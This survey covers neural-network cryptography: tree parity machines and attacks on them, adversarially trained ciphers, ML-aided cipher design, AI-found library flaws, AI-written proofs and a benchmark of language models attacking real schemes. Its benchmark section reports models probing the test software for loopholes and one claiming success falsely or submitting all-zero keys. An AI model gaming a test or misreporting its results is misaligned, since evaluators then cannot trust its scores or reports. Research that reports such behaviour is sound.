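The two parties, A and B, start with secret random weights. In each round they feed the same public random inputs into their machines and announce their outputs, which are one bit each. In the original scheme they change their weights when the outputs differ, and they end up with opposite weights. Most later papers use an equivalent version in which they change their weights when the outputs agree, and end up with equal ones. Ruttor, Kinzel and Kanter, in *Neural cryptography with queries*, state the rule for this version. Each party changes only the hidden units whose sign equals the common output, by

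w_k ← w_k + τ·x_k,

and moves any weight that leaves the allowed range back to the nearest limit.

The table works through one round with K = 3, N = 2 and L = 3.

| Hidden unit | Inputs | A's weights | A's sign | B's weights | B's sign | A's new weights | B's new weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (+1, −1) | (2, −1) | + | (3, 1) | + | (3, −2) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (+1, +1) | (−3, 1) | − | (1, 2) | + | (−3, 1) | (2, 3) |
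| 3 | (−1, +1) | (1, −2) | − | (−2, 0) | + | (1, −2) | (−3, 1) |

Both outputs are +1, so both parties update. A changes the weights only in unit 1, while B changes them in all three units. In unit 1, both first weights should increase by 1, but B's is already at the limit of 3 and stays there, so A's catches up. In units 2 and 3, only B's weights change, which moves them further from A's.

An eavesdropper sees the inputs and the two outputs, but not the signs of the hidden units. Four combinations of three signs have the product +1, so the eavesdropper doesn't know which units either party changed.

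### Why a listener falls behind

Kanter and colleagues found in simulations that with K = 3 and L = 3, the two machines synchronised after about 400 rounds, even when they had thousands of weights. They also simulated an eavesdropper who trained an identical machine on one party's outputs. With N = 101, the eavesdropper took about 125 times as long to synchronise as the two parties did. Even an eavesdropper who already knew all but one of the weights in each hidden unit was likely to lose track of the known weights. Kanter and colleagues had no proof that the scheme was secure but considered this clear evidence that it was.

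In *Analysis of Neural Cryptography* (2002), Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir explained why the parties have this advantage. When both parties change the same hidden unit, the distance between each pair of weights stays the same or, if one weight is stuck at a limit, shrinks. When only one party changes the unit, the distance can grow. The parties therefore need most of their moves to be coordinated.

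Suppose each machine has two hidden units, and that each unit has the same sign in both machines with probability p. The outputs agree only if both signs match or both differ. Since A and B update only when their outputs agree, the probability that a move is coordinated is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

For p = 0.8, this is 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. The eavesdropper has to update whenever A and B do, even when the eavesdropper's output differs from A's, so the eavesdropper's moves match A's only 80% of the time. The eavesdropper's machine gets closer to A's at first, but once the signs match about 80% of the time, the wrong moves push it away faster than the correct moves bring it closer.

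The scheme needs several hidden units. With only one, the parties would synchronise easily, but so would anyone else, because the public inputs alone would soon determine the weights.

### Three attacks

An eavesdropper who only copies the parties' procedure will usually fail, but others may succeed. Klimov and colleagues broke the scheme in three ways and called it "completely insecure".

In their genetic attack, the attacker starts with one machine and replaces it with four variants, one for each combination of hidden signs that fits the announced output. The population keeps growing like this up to a limit, after which the attacker deletes the machines whose outputs disagree with A's. In more than half of the tests with K = 3, N = 101, L = 3 and a limit of 2,500 machines, at least one machine matched A's weights before A and B had fully synchronised.

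The geometric attack corrects a single machine. If the attacker's output differs from A's, at least one hidden sign must be wrong, most likely that of the unit whose weighted sum is closest to 0. For sums of 5, −4 and 1, for example, a small error in the weights could easily have reversed the third sign but not the first. The attacker flips that sign and updates as usual. Klimov and colleagues started 100 such machines from random weights, and in more than 90% of tests at least one synchronised with A before B did.

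In the probabilistic attack, the attacker tracks how likely each weight is to have each of its 2L + 1 possible values, rather than imitating the parties. The attacker revises these probabilities after every announced output. In most tests, almost all the probability was on the correct values by the time A and B finished.

Kanter and colleagues had supported their scheme with a known theorem about machines whose weights never change. For L = 3, an observer who sees fewer than 2.63N outputs learns nothing about the weights. Klimov and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't protect the key, because an attacker needs only the final weights, not the initial ones. A weight that keeps hitting its limits soon stops depending on its initial value, which makes its later values easier to predict.

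### Larger weights and cooperating attackers

The inventors' reply was to increase L. Mislovaty, Perchenok and colleagues, in *A secure key-exchange protocol with an absence of injective functions*, found that the number of rounds A and B need grows roughly with L², while one geometric attacker's chance of success falls exponentially, as about

1.4·e^(−0.41L).

The attack's success rate is 41% at L = 3 and 2.3% at L = 10, where the parties need about ten times as many rounds. If this trend continues at larger L, then L works like the length of a key, since a modest amount of extra work for the users multiplies the attacker's work. For L ≈ 85 and more than 20,000 inputs per hidden unit, Mislovaty and colleagues estimated the work of an effective attack at more than 2^80. They also proposed shuffling some of the weights in each round, which mixes up the lists of probabilities used in the probabilistic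 attack.

The figure for L ≈ 85 is an extrapolation, because the formula gives each attacker about one chance in 10^15, which is too small to observe in a simulation. The formula also describes only one attack, and a better attack later defeated the defence.

Two of the inventors, Ido Kanter and Wolfgang Kinzel, helped develop that attack. *Cooperating Attackers in Neural Cryptography*, by Shacham, Klein and colleagues, describes 100 geometric attackers working together. Each attacker first corrects its least certain hidden unit, then all of them vote on the combination of signs and update to match the majority, which is right more often than a single attacker. Voting also makes the attackers more alike, which reduces the value of later votes, so they start voting only a third of the way through and then vote every second round. Their success rate stayed near 50% however large L was, so increasing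 L, which had been the main defence, doesn't work against this attack.

Ruttor and colleagues then replaced the random inputs with ones that A and B take turns choosing, so that the chooser's own hidden units have weighted sums of a fixed size H (after division by √N). A small H makes the signs of these sums harder for an attacker to predict, but if H is too small, A and B can't synchronise. For large L, A and B need H to be above about 0.36L to synchronise. The success of 100 cooperating attackers falls exponentially with L only if H is below about 0.38L.

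The gap between 0.36 and 0.38 is narrow. Increasing the number of attackers from one to 100 had lowered the upper limit from 0.45 to 0.38, and a slightly better attack could close the gap. Ruttor and colleagues concluded that users could make neural key exchange as secure as they wanted, but conceded that a clever algorithm might still destroy its security.

### Training a cipher against an eavesdropper

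Tree parity machines follow fixed rules designed by people. Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, asked whether networks could develop a cipher of their own. Working at Google Brain, they trained three networks named Alice, Bob and Eve, after the usual characters in cryptography. Alice receives a plaintext P and a key K and produces a ciphertext. Bob tries to reconstruct P from the ciphertext and K, while Eve tries to do so from the ciphertext alone. Every message has a fresh random key, which in the experiments was as long as the message, so a one-time pad would have been a perfect solution.

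In training, each network's weights are adjusted to reduce a number called its loss. Eve's loss is the difference between its guess and the plaintext,

L_E = Σ |P_i − P_Eve,i|,

and Bob's error L_B has the same form. At first sight, Alice and Bob should minimise L_B − L_E, so that Bob is as accurate as possible and Eve as wrong as possible. But if Eve got every bit wrong, it could get every bit right by flipping its answers. Abadi and Andersen therefore trained Alice and Bob to make Eve no better than a random guesser. For messages of N bits, their loss was

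L_AB = L_B + (N/2 − e)² / (N/2)²,

where e is the number of bits Eve gets wrong. With 16-bit messages, the second term is 1 if Eve gets all or none of the bits right, and 0 if it gets exactly half right. If Eve gets six bits wrong, the term is only 1/16, so Alice and Bob have little incentive to remove the last of the leakage.

Training alternated between one batch of examples for Alice and Bob and two for Eve. In one successful run, Bob soon learned to read the messages, and Eve gradually did too. After about 10,000 steps, Alice and Bob began to use the key in a way that Eve couldn't follow, and by 15,000 steps Eve was close to random guessing. Unlike a plain XOR with the key, the resulting cipher produced some values between 0 and 1, and flipping one key bit usually changed three to six of the 16 output values significantly.

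Fourteen of 20 runs on 16-bit messages reached this stage. For each one, Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob and trained a new Eve from scratch five times. The best new Eve got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, depending on the run. Ten of the 20 runs met their standard for success, which was that Eve got at least six bits wrong. A random guesser would get eight wrong on average, so even the best of these ciphers leaked information about the message. In a public-key version of the experiment, most runs failed, and the new Eve could often read messages nearly as well as Bob.

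Abadi and Andersen acknowledged that their method gives much weaker guarantees than conventional cryptography, but they intended it for use inside larger neural networks. Gradient descent usually can't train through a conventional cipher, because the cipher's output jumps instead of changing smoothly. It can train through a learned cipher, and training can also determine which information to hide. In another experiment, Alice published an estimate of one quantity without revealing a second, related quantity, while Bob used the key to get a better estimate of the first. Eve learned nothing about the hidden quantity beyond its general distribution. This could help keep sensitive data from one component of a system when that component is the only opponent.

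### Learning the one-time pad

Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, wanted a network simple enough that they could read the cipher it had learned. Their network turns each bit of the plaintext and key into an angle, 0 for a 0 and π for a 1. It then multiplies these angles by its weights, adds up the results, and converts each total a back into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula (1 − cos a)/2. Adding two angles of π gives a full turn, which is the same as 0, so adding angles is equivalent to XOR. If all the weights are whole numbers, every output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits, and anyone can write the cipher down.

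One cipher that the network learned against an ordinary Eve encrypts the bits p_0, …, p_7 with the key bits k_0, …, k_7 as follows:

| Ciphertext bit | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| c_0 | p_0 ⊕ k_3 |
| c_1 | p_3 ⊕ k_0 |
| c_2 | p_2 ⊕ k_0 ⊕ k_3 ⊕ k_4 ⊕ k_5 ⊕ k_6 ⊕ k_7 |
| c_3 | p_1 ⊕ k_0 |
| c_4 | p_4 ⊕ k_1 |
| c_5 | p_5 ⊕ k_2 |
| c_6 | p_6 ⊕ k_2 |
| c_7 | p_7 ⊕ k_1 |

The cipher uses k_0 to hide both p_1 and p_3. XORing c_1 and c_3 cancels the key bit and shows whether those two message bits are equal. The same method works for the pairs (p_5, p_6) and (p_4, p_7), so every ciphertext reveals three bits of information about an eight-bit message.

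Even so, no possible Eve could do better than chance against this cipher in training. The messages are random, so an Eve that detects that p_1 and p_3 are equal still has to guess whether both are 0 or both are 1. It gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time, for an average accuracy of 50%. In a real message, where some combinations of bits are much more likely than others, the same information could be very useful to an attacker.

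Coutinho and colleagues therefore gave Eve a chosen-plaintext attack, in which she receives two messages and a ciphertext and has to decide which message Alice encrypted. If p_1 and p_3 are equal in one message and different in the other, Eve can always identify the message encrypted with the cipher above. They also trained Eve much more than Alice and Bob. The table shows how many of 20 runs produced error-free communication and how many learned a one-time pad.

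| Message and key length | Ordinary Eve: no errors | Ordinary Eve: one-time pad | Chosen-plaintext Eve: no errors | Chosen-plaintext Eve: one-time pad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bits | 20 | 2 | 19 | 19 |
| 8 bits | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 16 bits | 11 | 0 | 20 | 19 |

The stronger opponent made a large difference, but the task was still easy. The researchers had designed the network so that it could represent a one-time pad, and had matched Eve to the kind of cipher the network could learn. Coutinho and colleagues left open whether a network can learn to encrypt a long message securely with a short key, as AES does, and they advised against using neural networks as ciphers in real systems.

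### Beating an opponent and proving security

A pseudorandom function must withstand every distinguisher up to a given size, whereas adversarial training tests a cipher against only one opponent, or a handful with the same design. Coutinho and colleagues wrote that being "secure against another neural network means nothing in terms of real security". Their eight-bit cipher shows this, because Eve scored 50% against it, the same as she would against a perfect cipher. They had to read the formulas and apply Claude Shannon's proof to know that the one-time pads were secure.

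Speck32/64 also shows that a network's failure to break a cipher is weak evidence that the cipher is secure. Networks like Gohr's fail beyond eight rounds, so a designer who used them to test a ten-round version would have wrongly concluded that it was safe from conventional attacks too.

Some schemes have a reduction, a proof that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a well-studied hard problem. For Rabin's signatures, that problem is factoring. AES has no such proof, but cryptanalysts have attacked it publicly for more than 25 years. A cipher produced by training a neural network has neither kind of support. It is also harder to study, because its rules are spread over many weights and the next training run will produce a different cipher. In Abadi and Andersen's experiments, half the runs failed under identical settings.

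Tree parity machines are better in this respect because their rules are simple and everyone can study the same scheme. But they also lack a proof that breaking them is as hard as solving a known hard problem, and attacks on them improved quickly once people began looking for weaknesses. According to Coutinho and colleagues, cryptanalysts have also broken three older encryption schemes based on chaotic neural networks.

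### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on adversarial training has moved towards radio links. In *Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation*, Kaaki, Slim and colleagues (2026) studied a system that transmits the meaning of a sentence as a set of numbers instead of its exact bits. Alice and Bob share a key, and Eve is a small transformer without it. They added a penalty to Alice's training that grows with an estimate of how strongly the signal Eve receives depends on the message.

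They measured success with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words and word pairs of a reconstructed sentence match the original. On the clearest channel they tested, with simple random noise, the penalty lowered Eve's score from 0.233 to 0.071, while Bob's fell only from 0.892 to 0.877. On a channel whose strength varied, the penalty lowered Bob's score more, from 0.745 to 0.659.

Kaaki and colleagues don't claim cryptographic secrecy, and they say that a larger or retrained Eve might do better, but they didn't test one. This is a serious gap, because four of Abadi and Andersen's 14 apparent successes turned out to be failures when Eve was retrained. The results are reasonable evidence that the method hinders a casual listener with a fixed receiver, but not that it would stop someone trying to break it.

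Other proposals make stronger claims. *Restricted Boltzmann machine as a probabilistic Enigma* (2025) uses a network that represents a probability distribution over patterns of bits, and encrypts by rearranging some of the network's parameters. It offers an enormous number of keys and a link to #P problems, which involve counting solutions and are generally at least as hard as NP problems. Neither property is enough to make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 2^88 keys, but anyone can break it by counting letters. And a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most of the instances a cipher produces.

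*Secure Text Mail Encryption with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) relies partly on keeping the encrypting network out of its users' reach. That conflicts with the usual assumption that only the key is secret.

In *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (2026), the sender represents each word as a mixture of three stored patterns and hides the mixture under a pseudorandom mask. The receiver removes the mask, and a network separates the patterns even if noise has damaged them. The secret key includes the seed that generates the mask. With a good generator and a fresh mask for every message, the mask alone would hide the message, as in an ordinary stream cipher, and the network would be useful for correcting transmission errors rather than for secrecy.

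## Neural networks as tools for designing and testing ciphers

A designer can use machine learning without putting a network inside the cipher. The finished cipher is then an ordinary algorithm that cryptanalysts can study as they study AES. Few researchers have worked on this approach. Of the 123 peer-reviewed papers in English that had cited Gohr by May 2024, Gerault and colleagues found five that used deep learning to support design.

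### Testing a new cipher automatically

Gohr's method doesn't transfer easily to a new cipher because its input difference and network layout suit Speck. Bellini, Gerault and colleagues automated the choice of both in *A Cipher-Agnostic Neural Training Pipeline with Automated Finding of Good Input Differences* (2023).

Their program looks for an input difference δ that leaves some bits of the output difference strongly biased after several rounds. It encrypts many random pairs with this difference and computes the score

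b(δ) = (1/n) · Σ | 0.5 − f_j |,

where n is the block size and f_j is the fraction of pairs in which bit j of the output difference is 1. With Gohr's difference on five-round Speck, bit 14 is 1 in 88% of pairs, so that bit alone adds 0.38 to the sum. Random data score about 0.004 when the program uses 10,000 pairs, and it ignores any difference that scores below 0.01.

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm that starts from 1,024 random differences and keeps the best 32. It then XORs these in pairs, flips a random bit in each result and scores the new candidates. After 50 generations it has tried at most 24,800 differences. By comparison, Gimli, which scrambles 384 bits at a time, has almost ten million differences with three or fewer active bits. An exhaustive search with the same three-bit limit would also miss the best difference found for the cipher LEA, which has five active bits.

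The network compares distant bits first and closer ones later, so it doesn't need to be given the way the cipher divides its block into words. Training starts on a few rounds of the cipher and continues with the same network as rounds are added. On Speck32/64, this method reached eight rounds and matched Gohr's accuracy after further training. Applying it to a new cipher takes between a few hours and a few days.

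The table sets some of the networks' results beside conventional ones that Bellini and colleagues cite.

| Target | Full rounds | Rounds the network detects | Accuracy on one pair | Conventional result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIGHT | 32 | 10 | 75.1% | A 10-round pattern that takes several hundred pairs to detect |
| LEA | 24 | 11 | 51.1% | An 11-round path with probability 2^−98 |
| Gimli | 24 | 11 | 52.7% | A distinguisher for all 24 rounds |

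The network does surprisingly well on LEA. An attacker who relied on the single 11-round path would need about 2^98 pairs, while one who summed the network's scores over roughly 9,000 pairs would get a result with 98% reliability. This comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, since a conventional analyst could also combine many paths.

Gimli, like Speck, shows that passing a neural test means only that one kind of attack failed. The network's result alone suggested a margin of 13 rounds, but analysts using conventional methods had already found a symmetry that distinguishes the full permutation from a random one.

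Networks also have limits in other kinds of attack. In an integral attack, for example, the analyst encrypts a set of plaintexts that covers every value of some chosen bits and looks for a pattern in the whole set of outputs. Each additional chosen bit doubles the set. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) explains that a network can therefore handle only a few such bits, which limits it to attacking fewer rounds of the cipher.

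Conventional tools can give a designer a firmer answer. Since 2012, cryptanalysts have described differential paths as constraints and used general-purpose solvers to search for the best one. If the solver finishes, the designer knows that no single path under those constraints is more likely than the one it found. A neural network that fails to learn provides no such bound. The two methods work best together, and Gerault reports that CLAASP, a library for automated cipher analysis, now includes a version of the evolutionary search.

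The pipeline is also good at catching simple design mistakes. Bellini and colleagues tested it on TEA, an old cipher in which every key has three others that encrypt identically. TEA adds two parts of the key to different copies of the data, then XORs the results. Flipping the top bit of both key parts flips the top bit of both sums, and the XOR cancels the change. When the pipeline could vary the key as well as the plaintext, it found this flaw within a few generations.

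### Searching for better components

Many ciphers get their nonlinearity from a substitution table, or S-box, such as the fixed table in AES. To resist differential cryptanalysis, an S-box should spread each nonzero input difference over as many output differences as possible, where differences are XORs. The table that sends 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 to 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 2 does this for three-bit inputs. An input difference of 1 produces the output differences 1, 7, 3 and 5, each for two of the eight inputs. Every other nonzero input difference also produces four output differences. No table can do better, because the inputs x and x ⊕ Δx always produce the same output difference. Functions that reach this limit are called almost perfect nonlinear, or APN.

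Designers also want high nonlinearity, which measures how far every XOR of output bits is from every XOR of input bits, with or without a constant added. AES's eight-bit table has a nonlinearity of 112. There are about 2^1684 invertible eight-bit tables, too many to try them all, so researchers have used evolutionary algorithms to look for good ones since at least 2004.

Heuristic searches have mostly produced worse S-boxes than algebraic methods. *On the Evolution of Boomerang Uniformity in Cryptographic S-boxes* (2022) cites a genetic algorithm combined with a tree search that reached a nonlinearity of 104. It adds that, for the usual criteria, it is simpler for a designer to take an algebraic S-box with known optimal properties and transform it into an equivalent one. *A characterisation of S-box fitness landscapes in cryptography* (2019) describes heuristic results as usually "subpar"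 compared with algebraic ones.

Some papers make their tables look better than they are by averaging the nonlinearity of the eight output bits. *On the Design of Chaos-Based S-boxes* (2020) points out that this average isn't the nonlinearity of the table. An attacker can use any of the 255 XOR combinations of output bits, so the table's nonlinearity is that of the weakest combination.

Search has had some practical successes. The designers of MARS, a candidate in the competition that produced AES, needed tables that met a list of requirements, and a heuristic method generated several. Other researchers have evolved tables that use less power or chip area. Search may be more useful for goals like these, which have no formula for the best answer.

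The hardest open question about S-boxes is whether an invertible APN table exists for eight bits or any larger even number. Designers would like one for eight bits because computers handle data in bytes. According to *Testing CCZ-equivalence to permutations via projections of Walsh zero spaces* (2026), invertible APN functions are plentiful for odd numbers of bits, but none exists for four bits and mathematicians know only one for an even number, six. Its discoverers found it with algebra, by transforming an APN function that was not invertible into one that was, rather than by searching through invertible tables.

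Language models have begun to help with the algebra instead. Two mathematicians used GPT-6 Astra to investigate three open problems for *Linearity bounds for APN functions* (2026). The model proposed and strengthened statements and developed proofs. *Optimal Reduced Representatives of Quadratic APN Permutations in Odd Dimension* (2026) also used AI to draft proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified some of the paper's statements. Such theorems may eventually help designers find better components, but they have not produced the eight-bit table.

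### Finding errors in cryptographic libraries

A strong cipher doesn't help if the program that runs it has a mistake. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model had found weaknesses in widely used cryptographic libraries. The errors were in the code rather than the underlying algorithms, and they affected implementations of TLS, which secures web traffic; SSH, which secures remote logins; and AES-GCM, which encrypts messages with AES and detects tampering. Some allowed an attacker to decrypt communications or forge certificates, the signed statements that tie a public key to a website.

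Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. It first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate agents then examined different files, ran the program and wrote reports. A final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Because most of the flaws were still unpatched, they published only hashes of three reports on cryptographic libraries, so that outsiders could later confirm the reports had existed.

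wolfSSL, an affected developer whose library has about two million lines of code, says the model's findings led to eight entries in the public catalogue of security flaws and a new release. The company says it was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other AI models, none of which had found these flaws.

A different AI system found flaws in OpenSSL, another very widely used library. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the security company AISLE, whose system found all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on 27 January. Some of the flaws dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. In April the system found five of the seven vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's next advisory. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* adds that half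 of the company's findings shipped with fixes AISLE had written. AISLE says its human researchers validated all twelve of the January findings.

Cryptographic code is harder to validate than most software. Standard tools can automatically detect a program writing outside its allotted memory, but they don't detect one accepting a forged certificate, because the program runs normally and gives the wrong answer. To find this kind of error, someone has to compare the code's behaviour with what the protocol requires.

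False alarms are a problem, though not an overwhelming one so far. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports on a scan of more than 1,000 projects, most of which were not cryptographic libraries. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical severity. They judged 90.6% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as that severe. These figures don't measure how many flaws the model missed.

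### Proving that code follows a standard

Finding bugs one at a time can't show that none are left. In formal verification, engineers specify exactly what a program should compute, translate the program into mathematical form, and prove that it matches the specification for every allowed input. A proof checker verifies each step, so it will reject a wrong proof from a language model as long as the checker itself works.

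Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (July 2026) described this process for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. Agents help to translate NIST's standards into Lean and write proofs that the code matches them. The Lean version follows the published standard closely enough for people to compare them line by line, and engineers can run it on official test cases. Microsoft released complete proofs for its implementations of ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3, which were already running in preview versions of Windows.

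Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, report that their team at Amazon had written all its proofs for ML-KEM's assembly code by hand. For ML-DSA, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code and proof for a routine called the number-theoretic transform, and the corresponding ML-DSA code, and asked for a proof of the ML-DSA code. Claude wrote a draft, and an engineer corrected it with Claude's help. The proofs for this routine and its inverse took two weeks.

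They then took a week to prove the code that generates random coefficients by discarding values outside the allowed range. In ML-KEM, this routine has 150 lines of code but needed 2,800 lines of proof. Kostic and Chapman don't say how long either ML-DSA proof would have taken by hand, so the time saved is unclear. There was also a closely related proof to copy from for each of the two.

In the Microsoft and Amazon projects, the models wrote proofs about code that engineers had written. Kostic and Chapman say the next step is proofs written without an existing example to follow, and agents that repeatedly optimise code and prove it correct again. AI-written proofs for production cryptography are established, but having AI write both the cryptographic code and its proofs is still mostly a plan.

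A proof also covers only the property that someone chose to state. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) studied code for systems that let anyone check a computation without repeating it. One function sets how much the problem shrinks in each round. Aleph, an AI prover, proved two theorems that each put an upper limit on the function's result. Both are useful, but a broken function that always returned 0 would also satisfy them. Klaus and colleagues found that people still had to choose the specifications, find the facts that stay true throughout a loop, and guide the harder algebra. This is a small sample, since Aleph proved only two of the project's theorems. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* similarly found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage it.

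Verification checks code against a specification, so it can miss mistakes in the specification itself. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verified library libcrux, reported two errors in the library's mathematical specification of ML-KEM and one in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. Amazon's proofs also establish that running time doesn't depend on secret data, but they don't rule out the power and radio leaks that let neural networks recover keys from chips. And proving code correct doesn't make the underlying mathematical problem harder to solve.

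### Designing stronger schemes

AI may help most before anyone writes code. Agents have found flaws in published designs, including the cipher SpoC and the lattice scheme KINDI. Anthropic expects AI reviews to become a powerful tool for developing standards, and hopes that models will design new schemes in the more distant future.

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to define pseudorandom functions, is more optimistic. She calls AI a new instrument "both for challenging existing cryptographic assumptions and for developing stronger ones" (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). An assumption here is a claim that some problem, such as LWE, is hard to solve. By "stronger" she presumably means more trustworthy, although cryptographers often call an assumption stronger when it claims more and is therefore riskier. She argues that AI could help to discover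 the fundamental limits on what it takes to break a scheme, and that designers should choose key sizes large enough to withstand better attacks. She also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.

So far there is much better evidence for the first half of her claim than for the second. A recovered key can prove that a model has broken a scheme, but there is no comparable way to show that a new problem proposed by a model is hard. Researchers would still have to attack the problem for years before relying on it, though AI could make those attacks more thorough and perhaps shorten the wait.

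## Language models that search for new attacks

Language models learned to attack real schemes only recently. In 2025, researchers mostly tested them on puzzles. Fluri and colleagues list several tests that used toy ciphers such as Vigenère, which people had broken by the nineteenth century. They also list a test by Maskey and colleagues that included both toy ciphers and texts encrypted with RSA and AES. Another test, AICrypto, used competition puzzles with planted weaknesses. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

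Fluri and colleagues' results show how quickly this changed. They gave Anthropic's models 49 real schemes with known practical attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, broke none, and often submitted an all-zero key or simply claimed success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly older but larger, broke nine, and Claude Mythos 5 broke 42.

### Testing models on real schemes

Those 49 schemes are the first tier of CryptanalysisBench. NIST chose AES and several later standards through open competitions, and 183 of the benchmark's 191 tasks are entries from four of those competitions. Nearly all of these entries lost. Nobody planted the weaknesses, and some went unnoticed for years. The second tier contains 142 schemes for which Fluri and colleagues knew of only a few attacks that could be run, all of them slow. They tested most of these schemes at full strength and in three weakened versions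 with fewer rounds or smaller keys. As a long-term challenge, they added the reduced-round ciphers in the first section's table, such as 7-round AES.

The security game depends on the scheme. In a forgery game, for example, the attack program may request authentication tags for messages of its choice and must then produce a valid tag for a new message. In other games, it must determine which of two messages a ciphertext contains. Guessing would win half of these games, so the program must win at least 17 of 20, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

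Each agent had two hours to develop an attack and could not search for published attacks on its target. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one of two runs succeeded.

| Tasks | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First tier | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Second tier, easy version | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
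| Second tier, medium version | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Second tier, hard version | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Second tier, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Between them, the models broke 14 second-tier schemes at full strength, but only the attacks on SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the designs themselves. Ten of the others exploited mistakes in the submitted code, such as a pointer error that made a hash function skip parts of the message, and two used gaps in a specification that allowed an insecure implementation. Some attacks on the weakened versions succeeded only because the weakening had accidentally introduced a new flaw.

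SpoC is a cipher for small devices that encrypts messages and detects tampering. It keeps an internal state, which initially contains the key, and scrambles it with a public permutation that anyone can reverse. The 128-bit version skips an initial scrambling step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found that the outputs for an empty message and a one-block message together reveal the whole state after a single scrambling. An attacker can then reverse that scrambling to recover the full 128-bit key. The attack needs two queries, while earlier public attacks either worked only on reduced versions or needed far more data against a smaller variant.

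KINDI is a lattice scheme for setting up a shared key. To save time, its designers left out the second encryption that Kyber uses to detect tampering, and they supported that choice with a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that this claim is false, because a slightly altered ciphertext may still give the same shared key. Whether the shared key stays the same depends on the secret key, so an attacker can recover the secret key by sending many altered ciphertexts and observing the reactions.

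### Recalling an attack or finding one

Success on the first tier doesn't prove that a model can find attacks, because the attacks may have been described in its training data. Fluri and colleagues found some clear cases of recall in the models' records of their work. For one cipher, Mythos 5 wrote that there were known attacks but that it had to work from first principles, so some apparent discoveries may be recalled attacks. However, recall alone was not enough. Giving agents the paper describing an attack helped on some tasks and hurt on at least one, where the agent followed the paper's demanding method and missed a less demanding forgery that it had found without the paper.

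A better test is an attack published after the models' training data ends. In May 2026, Biryukov and colleagues published such an attack on AIMer, a signature scheme that won South Korea's post-quantum competition. The attack works if someone uses the same secret with several different public values. Each value gives the attacker more equations, so the attack is harder with fewer values. The best published method takes about an hour with 15 values and about 33 hours with 11.

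None of the six models tested found that method, which was the published paper's central idea. Some recovered the secret by simpler linear algebra when they had more values. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did so with 25 values, by combining pairs of equations so that the unknown parts cancelled. The paper's own simple method needed about 109. The models were therefore reasoning about the scheme, and they improved on part of the paper.

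Most failures came when the agents had to turn an idea into a working program. They often identified the right weakness, then gave the equations to a general-purpose solver that didn't finish in time. With sixteen hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 first-tier schemes and solved 57 tasks it had failed before. In about 49 of those 57 tasks, it had already found the weakness in the two-hour run. It also broke SIKE after nearly nine hours, using the attack researchers published in 2022.

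When they could not break a full-strength scheme, most models spent the rest of their time looking for loopholes in the testing software. GPT-5.5 did this most, running hundreds of scripted sessions at a time. Opus 4.8 instead built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack on it and reported that it had failed.

### What a HAWK key hides

The agents in the benchmark worked for hours on many schemes. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview much longer to attack two important targets, and published the results in July 2026. One target was HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) notes that HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates NIST had advanced to the third round of its search for additional signature schemes.

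A HAWK secret key is a basis, a set of vectors that generates a lattice when added and subtracted. The public key gives the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them, but not their coordinates. A small example in two dimensions shows what an attacker has to do. Suppose the secret vectors are b_1 = (2, 1) and b_2 = (1, 1). The public key then tells everyone that the squared length of the combination x·b_1 + y·b_2 is

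5x² + 6xy + 2y².

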